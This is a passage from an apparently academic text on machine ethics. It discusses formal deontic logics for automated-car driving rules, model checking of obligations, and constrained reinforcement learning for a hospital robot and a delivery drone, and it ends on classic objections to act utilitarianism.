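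Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, surveyed a wider range of problems and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible. One source of difficulty is that options interact. In his example of a salad bar, two ingredients that taste good separately may be horrible together, so finding the best salad means considering every combination. The hospital robot faces the same problem if it has to choose which of 30 requests to accept during a shift and some of them interfere with each other. There are about 1.07 billion possible selections. Comparing them at a million a second would take about 18 minutes, but with 60 requests it would take more than 36,000 years.

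This counts against requiring a machine always to find the best act, but less against using total welfare as a guide. Stenseke mostly analyses exact solutions, and he notes that for many problems a fast method can find an answer within a known distance of the best one. A robot that reliably achieved 95% of the possible welfare would usually act wrongly by the strict act-utilitarian standard, but a utilitarian would have good reason to prefer it to one that was still calculating when Ben fell. Other theories don't easily avoid this difficulty, since Stenseke also found intractable problems in rule-based ethics and in approaches where a machine learns virtues.

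Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), recommends working from the bottom up, starting from the human practice in which a machine will take part. For a ward robot, this could mean learning from nurses which requests interfere with each other, so that it has to compare only a few selections instead of a billion.

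## Can dominance reasoning check the driving rules of an automated car?

Jeremy and HERA judge acts in one situation at a time. An engineer who already has a set of rules may instead want to know what they imply before thousands of cars follow them. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used DAU for this purpose. They translated part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal from Intel's company Mobileye for how automated cars should drive. In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), they revised the translation and ran an automatic checker on a model of a car's controller.

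### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed RSS because they thought test driving could not show that a car is safe enough. To confirm a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours, a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and the count would start again after every change to its planning software. They also accepted that no car can avoid every crash, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS therefore aims at cars that never cause a crash. In brief, a car must:

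1. not hit the car ahead;
2. not cut in recklessly;
3. wait for others to give it right of way instead of taking it;
4. be careful where visibility is limited;
5. avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

Exact definitions lie behind these phrases. Under the first rule, a car must keep at least this distance from the one ahead (or zero, if the result is negative):

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

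Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is the maximum acceleration it is allowed during that time, $b$ is the minimum braking required of it afterwards, and $B$ is the hardest braking by the front car that the rule allows for. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, $\rho$ is half a second, and $a$, $b$ and $B$ are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then about 29 metres, but it would be about 54 metres if the front car could stop instantly. A larger $B$ covers more emergencies but slows traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the following-distance model prevents collisions.

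RSS was still current in 2026, when Mobileye's web page *responsibility sensitive safety* presented the same five rules. The page also lists a Chinese industry standard from 2019 that bases its definitions of safe distance and proper response on RSS. *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company plans to run driverless taxis in an American city. According to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA already uses Mobileye's technology. These reports suggest commercial interest in Mobileye's cars, but they don't show how well the rules work on the road.

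### When a car has already broken a duty

Temporal logic describes what happens always, eventually or next. A duty written in it as a necessity could never be broken. Such a logic also can't be used to work out what to do after a breach, because "necessarily $p$" contradicts "not $p$", and anything follows from a contradiction.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the alternative with a car stuck behind a slower one. It can stay in its lane or pull out into the oncoming lane and risk a head-on collision. With invented values, its possible histories are:

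| What the car does | Value |
|---|---|
| Stays behind the slower car | 10 |
| Pulls out, then returns to its lane | 4 |
| Pulls out, then remains in the oncoming lane | −100 |

Staying behind dominates pulling out, because 10 is better than both 4 and −100. The car therefore ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, only the last two histories remain possible, and it then ought to return. The same values yield both duties, so no one had to write a separate rule for this case. A designer using temporal logic could write "if the car is in the oncoming lane, it returns within two steps", but would have to foresee each kind of breach.

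The result depends on the numbers. If a completed overtaking manoeuvre were worth 12 because it saves time, pulling out could lead to 12 or −100. Neither act would then dominate, so the car would be permitted to pull out, but it would still have a duty to return afterwards.

Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, discusses a standard puzzle about broken duties. A holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Suppose having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and any other fence 7. DAU then yields a duty to have no fence and a conditional duty to make any fence white. Both duties are consistent with there being a fence. But if a fence is inevitable, the duty to have none disappears, because ought implies can. Shea-Blymyer counts this as a flaw, because people can reason about rules they cannot keep.

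Duties can also carry over from one moment to the next. Someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today, seems to have a duty to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that such a duty carries over if the agent acts optimally today. This result is less useful than it sounds, because if staying at home today is optimal, it must already guarantee tomorrow's visit, so the agent cannot break tomorrow's duty. Expressing a duty that the agent could still break tomorrow requires Horty's obligations over whole strategies.

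### Not hitting the car ahead

Let $\phi$ stand for "the car hits the one ahead". The obvious translation of the first rule is

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: \neg\phi].$$

Suppose the road is icy and a crash is now unavoidable. No act guarantees $\neg\phi$, so the car no longer has this duty. (In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas described it as a duty that remains in force but cannot be met, which they corrected a year later.) They also offer a second translation:

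$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \phi]].$$

Under this duty to refrain, the car ought to see to it that it does not deliberately bring about a crash. If a crash is unavoidable, the car does not bring it about in the *dstit* sense, so it fulfils the duty trivially. An engineer can therefore leave the rule in force permanently, without a program that works out when it lapses. The duty to refrain also applies over long periods, whereas a plain duty never to hit another car would hardly ever hold, because no act today guarantees that the car never will.

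But the duty to refrain is far too weak to replace the RSS rule. A car that follows two metres behind another at motorway speed does not guarantee a crash, because the car ahead might not brake. It therefore counts as refraining, although RSS forbids such driving. A closer translation would build the assumption about braking into the result:

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: \neg\phi \lor b],$$

where $b$ means that the car ahead brakes harder than the limit $B$. A car that keeps its distance and brakes in time can guarantee this for the next few seconds, but a tailgating car cannot.

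### Giving and taking the right of way

For the third rule, let $p$ mean that the car drives through a junction and $G$ that everyone else gives way to it. Taking the right of way is then $p \land \neg G$, and the naive translation is

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: \neg(p \land \neg G)].$$

This requires every optimal act to guarantee that either the car stays out of the junction or everyone else gives way. Suppose the road is wet and the car will slide into the junction whatever it does. Then every optimal act must guarantee that everyone else gives way. The car would be obliged to make the other drivers give way, which is normally beyond its control.

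Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reject this as unreasonable and adopt what they call a more passive rule. With $g$ for "the car has been granted the right of way" and $\Box$ for "always", it is

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: \Box(\neg g \to \neg p)].$$

This does not solve the problem, because "if the car has not been granted the right of way, it stays out" is logically equivalent to "either the car has been granted the right of way or it stays out". If the car can't stay out, it again follows that the car ought to see to it that it is granted the right of way.

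In a realistic model of the slide, no act guarantees that the others yield, so the duty lapses. The strange duty arises only if an engineer insists that the rule holds in every situation. A duty to refrain from taking the right of way would avoid this, because a sliding car does not determine whether others yield. However, a car that speeds into a junction on the chance that everyone will brake would also fulfil that duty.

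If every car only waits, traffic stops. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a group obligation: the cars together ought to grant somebody the right of way. As in the Whiff and Poof case, this obligation doesn't settle what any one car should do. RSS is more specific because it uses signs, lights and road layout to give some routes priority. A car with priority must still brake, if it has room to stop, for one already stuck in the junction.

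Translation was more helpful for a sixth rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas took it from a remark in the original proposal that a car changing lanes should not have to wait for a perfect gap. In 2020 they wrote this as a duty not to insist on waiting, which a car that waited would break. In 2021 they made it a permission, which fits the remark better. They left out the rules on visibility and avoidable accidents as too vague, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do define the rule on avoidable accidents. If another car fails to respond properly, the automated car must perform an evasive manoeuvre that would avoid a collision if the other car carried on as before, provided that the manoeuvre respects its duties towards every other car.

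### Accidents between other cars

A car can contribute to a crash without being in it. If it brakes repeatedly, the car behind may have to brake too, and a third car may run into that one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that RSS allows a car to facilitate such accidents. With $\phi$ now standing for "two other cars crash", their argument has four steps:

1. RSS makes a car responsible only for collisions between itself and others, so it need not refrain from bringing about $\phi$.
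2. It is therefore allowed to refrain from refraining.
3. In stit logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing:
$$[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \phi]]] \equiv [\alpha\ \mathit{dstit}: \phi].$$
4. RSS therefore allows the car to bring about $\phi$.

The equivalence in step 3 is correct. If some of the car's acts guarantee the crash and others don't, refraining means choosing an act that doesn't guarantee it, so refraining from refraining means choosing one that does.

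Step 1 is doubtful. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite two remarks by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but these are about how a car should calculate the limits on its own driving. It should work out the limits separately for each neighbouring car, then obey them all at once. This keeps the limits from contradicting each other and makes the safety proof manageable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't say in either remark that crashes between other cars don't matter, and the stated aim of RSS is a car that is never part of the cause of an accident.

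However, RSS has a gap because its definitions don't limit how far a car may provoke mistakes by others. They let a front car brake as hard as $B$ and leave the rear car to keep a safe distance. If everyone complied, nobody would crash, so a pile-up requires somebody else to break the rules. Mobileye now explains the fifth rule as allowing a car to swerve to avoid a crash only if this would not cause a different collision. That wording could cover crashes between other cars, but it applies to emergency manoeuvres, not careless braking.

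Step 2 also needs more support, because permissions in DAU depend on the values of histories, not on whether a list of rules omits a prohibition. If the value function counts everyone's injuries, a car may have a duty not to brake erratically even if no rule prohibits it.

Finally, the derivation has the gust-of-wind problem. Repeated braking makes a crash more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the formula doesn't apply to the ordinary cases of facilitation that motivated it.

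### Checking a car's obligations automatically

A designer also needs to know whether a particular controller has the intended duties. Model checking answers this for a given model of the machine, whereas Lyon and van Berkel's proof search determines what follows from a set of obligations in general. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas represent the car as a network of situations linked by acts. An act may have several possible results, and each link has a number. A rule combines the numbers along a path, called a history, into a single value. For example, each number could be the time left before a collision, and the value could be the shortest such time on the path.

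To test whether the car ought to see to it that $A$, the program works as follows:

1. For each available act, it builds a copy of the model in which the car must begin with that act.
2. It finds the lowest and highest values that can follow.
3. It discards an act if its highest value is below another act's lowest value.
4. For each remaining act, it uses an ordinary model checker to test whether $A$ is true on every path. If so, the car has the duty.

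The stated complexity is

$$O\big(2\sigma(|T| + c_\lambda + |T|\cdot 2^{|\phi|})\big),$$

where $|T|$ is the size of the model, $\sigma$ is the largest number of links leaving any situation, $c_\lambda$ is the cost of finding the lowest and highest values, and $|\phi|$ is the length of the formula to be tested. Large models are therefore manageable, but each extra symbol in the formula can double the work. Conditional duties are harder, because the program must also explore the paths on which the condition holds. With three links from each situation and a condition that takes ten steps to settle, there could be 59,049 paths.

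The third step differs from Horty's test because the program compares whole ranges of values. Horty replaced this overcautious ordering with a comparison in each state. The program would therefore report that the hospital robot may stay on the dock, which DAU forbids.

The program may keep acts that are dominated in Horty's sense, but it never discards an act that isn't. Any duty it reports is therefore a duty under DAU. But it can miss duties, and it can report permissions that DAU denies, which is the more dangerous mistake in a car.

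Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. In their first model, a reckless driver could hit the car in almost any situation. The car alone could not guarantee that it would avoid a collision, even at the next step, so it had no duty to avoid one. It lacked even a duty never to collide *given* that it never collides, because their definition of a conditional duty requires the chosen act to guarantee the result on all its histories, including those on which the condition fails.

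### Where the values come from

In a second model, a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield and another driver was aggressive. When the designers gave yielding a high enough value, it became the only optimal act, and the car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. When they changed only the numbers, so that refusing to yield was also optimal, the car no longer had that duty and was permitted to drive aggressively.

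A designer can therefore adjust the values until they produce the desired duties, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest automating this. The check can still reveal side effects. For example, when they made cruising politely the optimal act, the car lost its permission to leave the motorway early, which an ambulance might need. But if the values were chosen to fit the rules, the check can't show that the rules are good.

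Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also assume that all agents share one value function, since RSS expects every car to follow the same rules to avoid collisions. Real drivers have different aims, and giving each agent its own values can change what it ought to do, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shea-Blymyer describes a similar game in which one player has two left shoes and the other has two right. Each player ought to keep both shoes, judging by their own payoffs, although both would do better if each gave one away.

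An act utilitarian treats the shared value function as a moral standard, not a prediction about what drivers want. DAU does not require other drivers to maximise it, because dominance reasoning covers everything they might do. The assumption of a shared value function matters more for group obligations. If two manufacturers gave their cars different values, the cars would have no common ranking from which to derive a duty to give somebody the right of way.

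### Duties that nobody intended

In DAU, whatever is true on every history of every optimal act is an obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that this can include facts unrelated to why the designer assigned the values. Suppose staying behind the slower car always keeps the automated car's energy use below a certain level. The automated car then ought to keep its energy use below that level, even if the designer assigned the values solely to prevent head-on collisions.

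This doesn't change what the car does, since it would stay in its lane anyway. But it can mislead people who read a list of the car's duties. A regulator might conclude that the manufacturer cares about energy, or that a car had committed two wrongs if it pulled out and used more energy.

A designer can test for this by adding an option to the model. Suppose the car could also stay behind in a driving mode that has the same value but uses more energy. Both ways of staying behind would then be optimal, so the energy duty would disappear while the duty to stay in the lane remained. If saving energy did raise an option's value, the added mode would have a lower value and the energy duty would remain.

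## What changes when a learning agent maximises expected value?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set the values in their motorway models by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. It tries an act, receives a number called a reward, and gradually favours the acts that lead to more reward in the long run. The designer may see that the program performs well without knowing which results it reliably produces.

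The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the situations the agent can be in, the acts available in each, the probability that an act leads from one situation to another, and the reward for entering each one. (Computer scientists call the situations "states", but they depend on the agent's own acts, so they are not the states of a decision table.) A policy assigns an act to every situation. The value of following policy $\pi$ from situation $s$ is

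$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big],$$

where $R(s_t)$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every situation.

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, but it can also change which act is best. Suppose the hospital robot can give Ann relief worth 4 now or relief worth 5 one step later. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, waiting is worth 4.5, so the robot should wait. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, waiting is worth only 3.5, so it should give the relief now. An act utilitarian who gives equal benefits equal weight has no moral reason to prefer a benefit just because it comes earlier.

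### From the best act to an obligation

In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas designed expected act utilitarianism (EAU) for learning agents. They kept Horty's branching histories and his *cstit* operator but ranked acts by expected value instead of dominance. Horty would treat the nurse's choice as a state, whereas EAU includes it in the probabilities of what happens next. A learning agent can estimate these probabilities from experience. If the nurse looked in on Ben on 300 of the last 1,000 rounds, the agent can estimate a 30% chance that she will do so on the next one. This partly answers Horty's doubt about where the probabilities would come from, at least while her habits stay the same.

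Let $Pr(m' \mid m)$ be the probability that an act $K$ leads from moment $m$ to moment $m'$. The quality of $K$ is

$$Q(K) = \sum_{m'} Pr(m' \mid m)\, \max_{K'} Q(K'),$$

where $K'$ ranges over the acts available at $m'$. If no choices remain after $K$, its quality is simply the average value of its histories. An agent ought to see to it that $A$, written $\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A]$, if every act of the highest quality guarantees $A$.

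Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate this with an agent that can choose $K_2$, which ends in a fair gamble, or $K_1$, which leads to a second choice:

| First act | Second act | Possible values | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | $K_3$ | 7 for certain | 7.0 |
| $K_1$ | $K_4$ | 8 (70%) or 4 (30%) | 6.8 |
| $K_2$ | (none) | 10 (50%) or 5 (50%) | 7.5 |

After $K_1$, the agent would do best to choose $K_3$, so the quality of $K_1$ is 7.0. The quality of $K_2$ is 7.5, so $K_2$ is the only optimal act. The sentence $B$ is true on both histories of $K_2$, so the agent ought to see to it that $B$. The sentence $H$ is true only on the history worth 10. The agent has no duty to bring about $H$, but it ought to ensure that $H$ has a probability of at least 0.5. Duties of this form solve a problem that chance caused for Horty's logic. Even if the hospital robot's motor sometimes fails, the robot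 can have a duty to make it at least 95% likely that Ann gets her medicine.

Dominance act utilitarianism (DAU) yields no duty to bring about $B$ here, because neither first act dominates the other and $B$ is false if the agent chooses $K_1$ and then $K_3$. EAU gives a definite answer, but it depends on small differences in value. If the certain result were worth 7.6 instead of 7, $K_1$ would be the only optimal act and the duty would disappear. Since a learning agent works with estimated values, a small error in its estimates can create or remove an obligation.

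The formula also assumes that the agent will choose well later, because it uses the best of the later acts. Agreeing to write the book review therefore has a quality of 10 for Professor Procrastinate, even if he will certainly never write it, so EAU gives the possibilist answer. This assumption is reasonable for a program that reliably follows its policy, but less so for a robot whose afternoon schedule is controlled by another program.

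To connect EAU with ordinary reinforcement learning, let the value of a history be its discounted total of rewards. Each history then consists of a first step, with its reward, and a continuation that counts $\gamma$ times as much. Averaging over histories gives

$$Q(K) = \sum_{m'} Pr(m' \mid m)\big(R(m') + \gamma \max_{K'} Q(K')\big).$$

EAU defines its optimal acts by the Bellman equation, which also defines the best act in an MDP, so the two have the same optimal acts. A program can therefore find them by standard value iteration, which applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. To test for a duty, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program makes each optimal act in turn the only possible first act, then uses the existing model checker PRISM to check whether $A$ holds.

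### Finding obligations in a trained agent

Somebody has to propose an obligation before this test can check it. A designer might think to check whether a nurse robot ought to help a patient eventually, but not whether it also ought to speed away afterwards with a probability of at least 0.4. Listing every obligation is impractical, because even a small agent can have more than 100,000 of modest length, most of them trivial.

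Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a tool that learns which obligations a particular person finds interesting. The person first rates ten random obligations on a scale from 0 to 100. In each of the next 20 rounds, the tool proposes one obligation and uses the person's rating to improve its predictions. It proposes only obligations that the model checker confirms the agent has.

A pilot study of the tool involved four graduate students in computer science who knew formal logic and MDPs. The agent lived in a small grid with a start, a goal, two walls and a cliff. It moved in its chosen direction 70% of the time and slipped in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. The students imagined that they were evaluating a system trained to reach the goal and avoid obstacles. After the training rounds, each student rated a mix of twenty obligations, ten selected by the tool and ten random.

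| | Selected by the tool | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating (0–100) | 66.38 | 12.50 |
| Average share of each student's top-rated quarter | 95% | 5% |

The difference is large, but random obligations are a weak baseline. One random obligation concerned the chance of staying inside a wall until falling off the cliff, although the agent could never enter the wall. The tool also separated interesting obligations from random ones better than it ranked the interesting ones. Its predictions correlated at 0.77 with the students' ratings overall, but at only 0.16 among the obligations it had selected.

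The ratings measured how interesting the students found the obligations, not how useful they were. One selected obligation was to reach the goal with a probability above 0.6. It interested the students because it concerned the agent's task, but the agent would meet it whichever action it took first. The study also didn't test whether the students could predict the agent's behaviour better or find a fault in its reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that the grid had no ethical content, so the study can't show that the tool finds morally important obligations.

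### Obligations over a whole policy

In the 2022 version of EAU, a duty depends only on what the agent's next act guarantees. Suppose the certain result in the earlier example is worth 10, so the best plan is now $K_1$ followed by $K_3$, and suppose a sentence $A$ is true only on that path. An optimal agent will bring about $A$, but EAU gives it no duty to do so, because after $K_1$ the agent could still choose $K_4$.

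*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) adds a second kind of obligation, the strategic obligation, adapted from Horty's obligations over strategies. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure whatever every optimal policy guarantees. In the example, the agent now ought to ensure $A$.

Their program checks such an obligation in three steps:

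1. It finds an optimal policy by value iteration.
2. It deletes every act that the policy doesn't select, which leaves a process with chance but no choices.
3. It uses a model checker called Storm to test whether the required result holds.

If several policies are optimal, the program picks one and checks only that one. It may then report an obligation that does not hold under the definition, because another optimal policy would not meet it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that a designer could extend the program to check every optimal policy.

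The method can handle fairly large models. One model, of a cart balancing a pole, had 50,000 situations and more than three million possible transitions. The method took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor for each of the seven obligations with reported times.

### Keeping a drone away from a playground

If the optimal policy fails the check, the designer has to change something. The main example of the 2024 paper is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. It receives a reward of 10 at the hospital and −1 everywhere else, so it learns to take the shortest route, which passes over a playground. Its chosen move succeeds 70% of the time. Since the wind makes an absolute ban impossible to guarantee, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas impose the duty

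$$\otimes[\alpha\ \textit{s-stit}: P_{\ge 0.75}(\Box\,\neg \mathit{playground})],$$

which requires a probability of at least 0.75 that the drone never enters the playground. (The "s" stands for "strategic".) No policy can achieve more than 0.998, and the detour is almost twice as long. They say that a real threshold should come from a risk analysis. A threshold of 0.75 would allow the drone to cross the playground on one flight in four.

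Their second algorithm adjusts the policy without changing the reward. It treats the policy as a set of probabilities for choosing each act in each situation and calculates two gradients, directions in which to change those probabilities. One raises the expected reward, the other the chance of avoiding the playground. They compared three ways of using this:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Try 100 mixtures of the safest policy and the most rewarding one | The best policy that meets the duty is the safest one |
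| Follow the average of the two gradients | Avoidance rises to almost 1, but expected reward falls from 142 to just under 110 |
| Follow the avoidance gradient below the threshold and the reward gradient above it | Avoidance stays around 0.75, with an expected reward of almost 120 |

The third method gives nearly 10% more reward than the others. The duty lowers the drone's reward from the original 142 by about 22 units, or by less if the search missed a better policy. Since the avoidance probability moves back and forth across the threshold, a designer should keep a policy whose probability meets it.

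A separate test used 24 random grids in which the agent did not know the rewards at first. Entering a square with a coin gave a reward, but the agent had a duty to keep its probability of avoiding these squares above 0.75. While it explored, a program called a shield blocked acts that would violate the duty. When the agent also used the alternating method, its own policy became safer, although its probability of obeying the duty levelled off below 0.75 on average. When it learned only from rewards behind the shield, its probability of obeying the duty without the shield fell below 0.2, because the shield had blocked those moves and the agent had never learned to avoid the coins itself.

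Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried a duty with an exception, under which the drone could cross the playground if it visited a checkpoint that inspected its cargo. Avoiding the playground gave a reward of almost 120, whereas visiting the checkpoint gave less than 40. The reward was lower with the checkpoint because the policy depended only on the drone's current location. It couldn't choose the short route based on whether the drone had already passed inspection, so duties that refer to the past need an agent with some memory.

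In another test, the checkpoint had a high reward, so the drone ought to reach it with probability at least 0.7. If the drone went north instead, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6. The paper presents the second duty as one that applies after a violation, like the overtaking car's duty to return to its lane. But a drone that the wind blows north hasn't violated anything, because its duty was to make success likely and it did so.

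*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents a simpler method for the same problem. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the duty, then goes through the situations one by one. In each, it switches to a different act only if that act gives a high enough chance of compliance and raises the reward. It stops when no such switch remains, which can leave the agent with a poor policy. In a model with six situations, it stopped at an expected reward of 26.03 when 78.71 was possible. Adding random switches helped, but for a harder duty at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

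Makarova and Abbas's proof that the policy always continues to meet the duty has a gap, because the algorithm measures an act's chance of success only from the situation in which the agent performs it. Suppose an agent must have at least a 50% chance of reaching a goal. It has a 60% chance of reaching a junction, from which a safe act always succeeds. A more rewarding act that succeeds 60% of the time from the junction would pass the algorithm's test but reduce the overall chance of success to 36%. A designer should therefore check the final policy separately, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments.

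### Constraints and penalties

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the drone enters the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prefer a constraint because balancing rewards becomes more arbitrary as the number of moral conflicts grows, and because a logical formula makes the trade-off visible. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Route | Expected reward | Flights that cross the playground |
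|---|---|---|
| Direct | 140 | 90% |
| Middle | 120 | 20% |
| Long | 110 | 0% |

Under a constraint that allows crossings on at most 25% of flights, the drone can't take the direct route, so it takes the middle one. To get the same result with a penalty, the designer must set it between about 29 and 50 units per crossing. With a smaller penalty the drone takes the direct route, and with a larger one it takes the long route. If the designer later doubles the other rewards, the penalty must be between 57 and 100, whereas the same constraint still results in the middle route.

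An act utilitarian would nonetheless have a good reason to use a penalty, because it can represent how much harm a crossing does. If the average harm is 60 units, the middle route is worth only 108 and the drone should take the long one. If it is 10 units, the direct route is best, at 131. The constraint selects the middle route in both cases. It gives no weight to improvements beyond the threshold, and below the threshold it gives no weight to how much the hospital's patients would lose. A designer who can't compare contamination and delay on one scale may still prefer the constraint, but is then no longer maximising total welfare.

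In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) penalised violations instead of rewarding compliance. If a hospital robot earned a reward for every minute it kept a corridor clear, it could earn more by working slowly. However, designers using the penalty method had to find suitable penalties by trial and error.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) replaces this tuning with an algorithm. The designer ranks the rules by importance, and the algorithm calculates penalties large enough that an optimal policy minimises violations in that order. Penalties of this size work much like a constraint, but without a threshold. If avoidance ranked above speed, the drone would take the long route, because no amount of time saved could make up for a single extra crossing.

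Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, criticise a related method for using a fixed ranking. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but they note that in another situation a promise might matter more than a person's welfare. The objection applies to ranked penalties too. A designer could write exceptions into the rules, but would have to foresee them.

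### Is an obligation more than what the reward favours?

Before anyone adjusts the drone's policy, its best policy will almost certainly take it across the playground. By the 2024 definition, the drone therefore has a strategic obligation to make a crossing very likely. Few people would call this a moral obligation.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas answer that whoever chooses a reward function builds ethical and social values into it without stating them, and that the logic makes these values explicit. Saying that an agent has an obligation means that it brings about a certain result by acting optimally. They do not endorse the values or commit themselves to an ethical framework. On this reading, the drone's obligation to cross the playground is a useful warning that its reward leaves something out.

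I think this answer works for checking an agent but not for correcting one. The duty to avoid the playground comes from the designer, and the second algorithm changes the drone's policy but not its reward. So by the definition, the corrected drone still ought to cross the playground, and it now violates that obligation on most flights.

Makarova and Abbas distinguish two rewards. The explicit reward represents the agent's mission, such as a quick delivery. The implicit reward determines the designer's duties, which are whatever acting optimally under that reward would guarantee. The agent should first maximise the implicit reward and then, among the policies that do so, choose the one that best accomplishes its mission.

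However, nobody writes down the implicit reward, and Makarova and Abbas admit that this threatens to make the account circular. To assign the implicit values, a designer needs a criterion for which histories are good, and would naturally state it as a logical formula like the duty itself. The values then add nothing, although Horty's approach was supposed to derive duties from them. One could accept this and use van Berkel and Lyon's models, which mark some acts as ideal without using numbers.

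Makarova and Abbas also equate meeting a duty with acting optimally by the implicit reward, but the two can differ. At even odds, the hospital robot's only optimal act is going to Ann, so it ought to leave its dock. It would also meet that duty by leaving the dock to help Ben, which is not optimal. The two coincide only if the implicit reward ranks every policy that meets the duty equally high and every other policy lower.

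Knoks and Slavkovik's account suggests a more direct test, which is to ask what the reward function represents. If it represents the agent's own interests, the "ought" derived from it is one of self-interest. Calling the agent's behaviour moral requires a separate reward function that represents morality. They therefore object to mixing mission rewards with moral penalties, because the resulting number measures neither self-interest nor morality. If the hospital robot's reward counts deliveries, the EAU formula only describes how to deliver things efficiently, but if the reward is the total undiscounted welfare of everyone the robot affects, its obligations under EAU are those of an act utilitarian who judges by expected consequences.

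Even a moral reward function explains little about why an agent acts as it does. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a single number allows an act to be good or bad in only one respect, whereas people usually give several reasons for and against it. The robot could report that it ought to go to Ann because the expected value of doing so is 5, while that of helping Ben is 4. To add that Ann is in pain and that Ben might fall, it would need a separate record of how each act affects each patient.

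## Which objections to act utilitarianism remain when the agent is a machine?

If a designer sets the hospital robot's reward to the total welfare of everyone it affects, the robot is open to the standard objections to act utilitarianism, which philosophers wrote with human agents in mind. Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, separates objections about the agent from objections about the people the agent affects. A designer may be able to avoid the first kind by building an unusual agent, but the second kind applies whatever the design.

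### Killing one patient to save five

In Grau's version of the best-known objection, a doctor kills a healthy but lonely person and uses the organs to save five others, who together will have more happiness than that person would have had. If no other act produces more total happiness, act utilitarianism requires the killing. The robot R1 faced much the same choice in intensive care.

If each life saved counts as 1 unit, the life taken counts as −1, and each of the five recipients survives with probability $p$, killing has an expected value of $5p - 1$. When the only alternative is to do nothing, EAU requires killing whenever $p$ is above 0.2, while DAU requires it only if at least one recipient survives in every state and more than one in some state. If all the transplants might fail, neither act dominates and DAU permits both. The objection is that the doctor must not kill, so permitting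 both acts hardly answers it.

Utilitarians usually reply that people would avoid hospitals if doctors killed patients to raise total welfare, and critics then stipulate that nobody will find out. Secrecy is harder to assume for a machine. A hospital would run the same program on every ward for years, and if one case were discovered, every patient would learn what the program might do to them. So a designer who cares only about total welfare has a good reason to build in a ban on killing patients. The ban makes the objection less of a practical worry, but it would rest on the risk of discovery, whereas most people think the killing wrongs the victim even if it stays secret.

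Caspar Oesterheld replies differently in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He defends preference utilitarianism, which equates welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. He argues that if nobody wants a machine to harvest organs, a machine that satisfies preferences won't do it. But five people with failing organs may well want it. Suppose the victim and the five patients each have a wish to live worth 100 units, and each outraged member of the public has a preference against the killing worth 1. Killing the victim satisfies 500 units and frustrates the victim's 100, so more than 400 people must be outraged to protect the victim. A victim the public disliked would have less protection.

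### The separateness of persons

A person may sensibly accept pain now for a greater benefit later, because the same person gets both. John Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, where one person suffers the loss and others get the benefit. In the passage Grau quotes, Rawls wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

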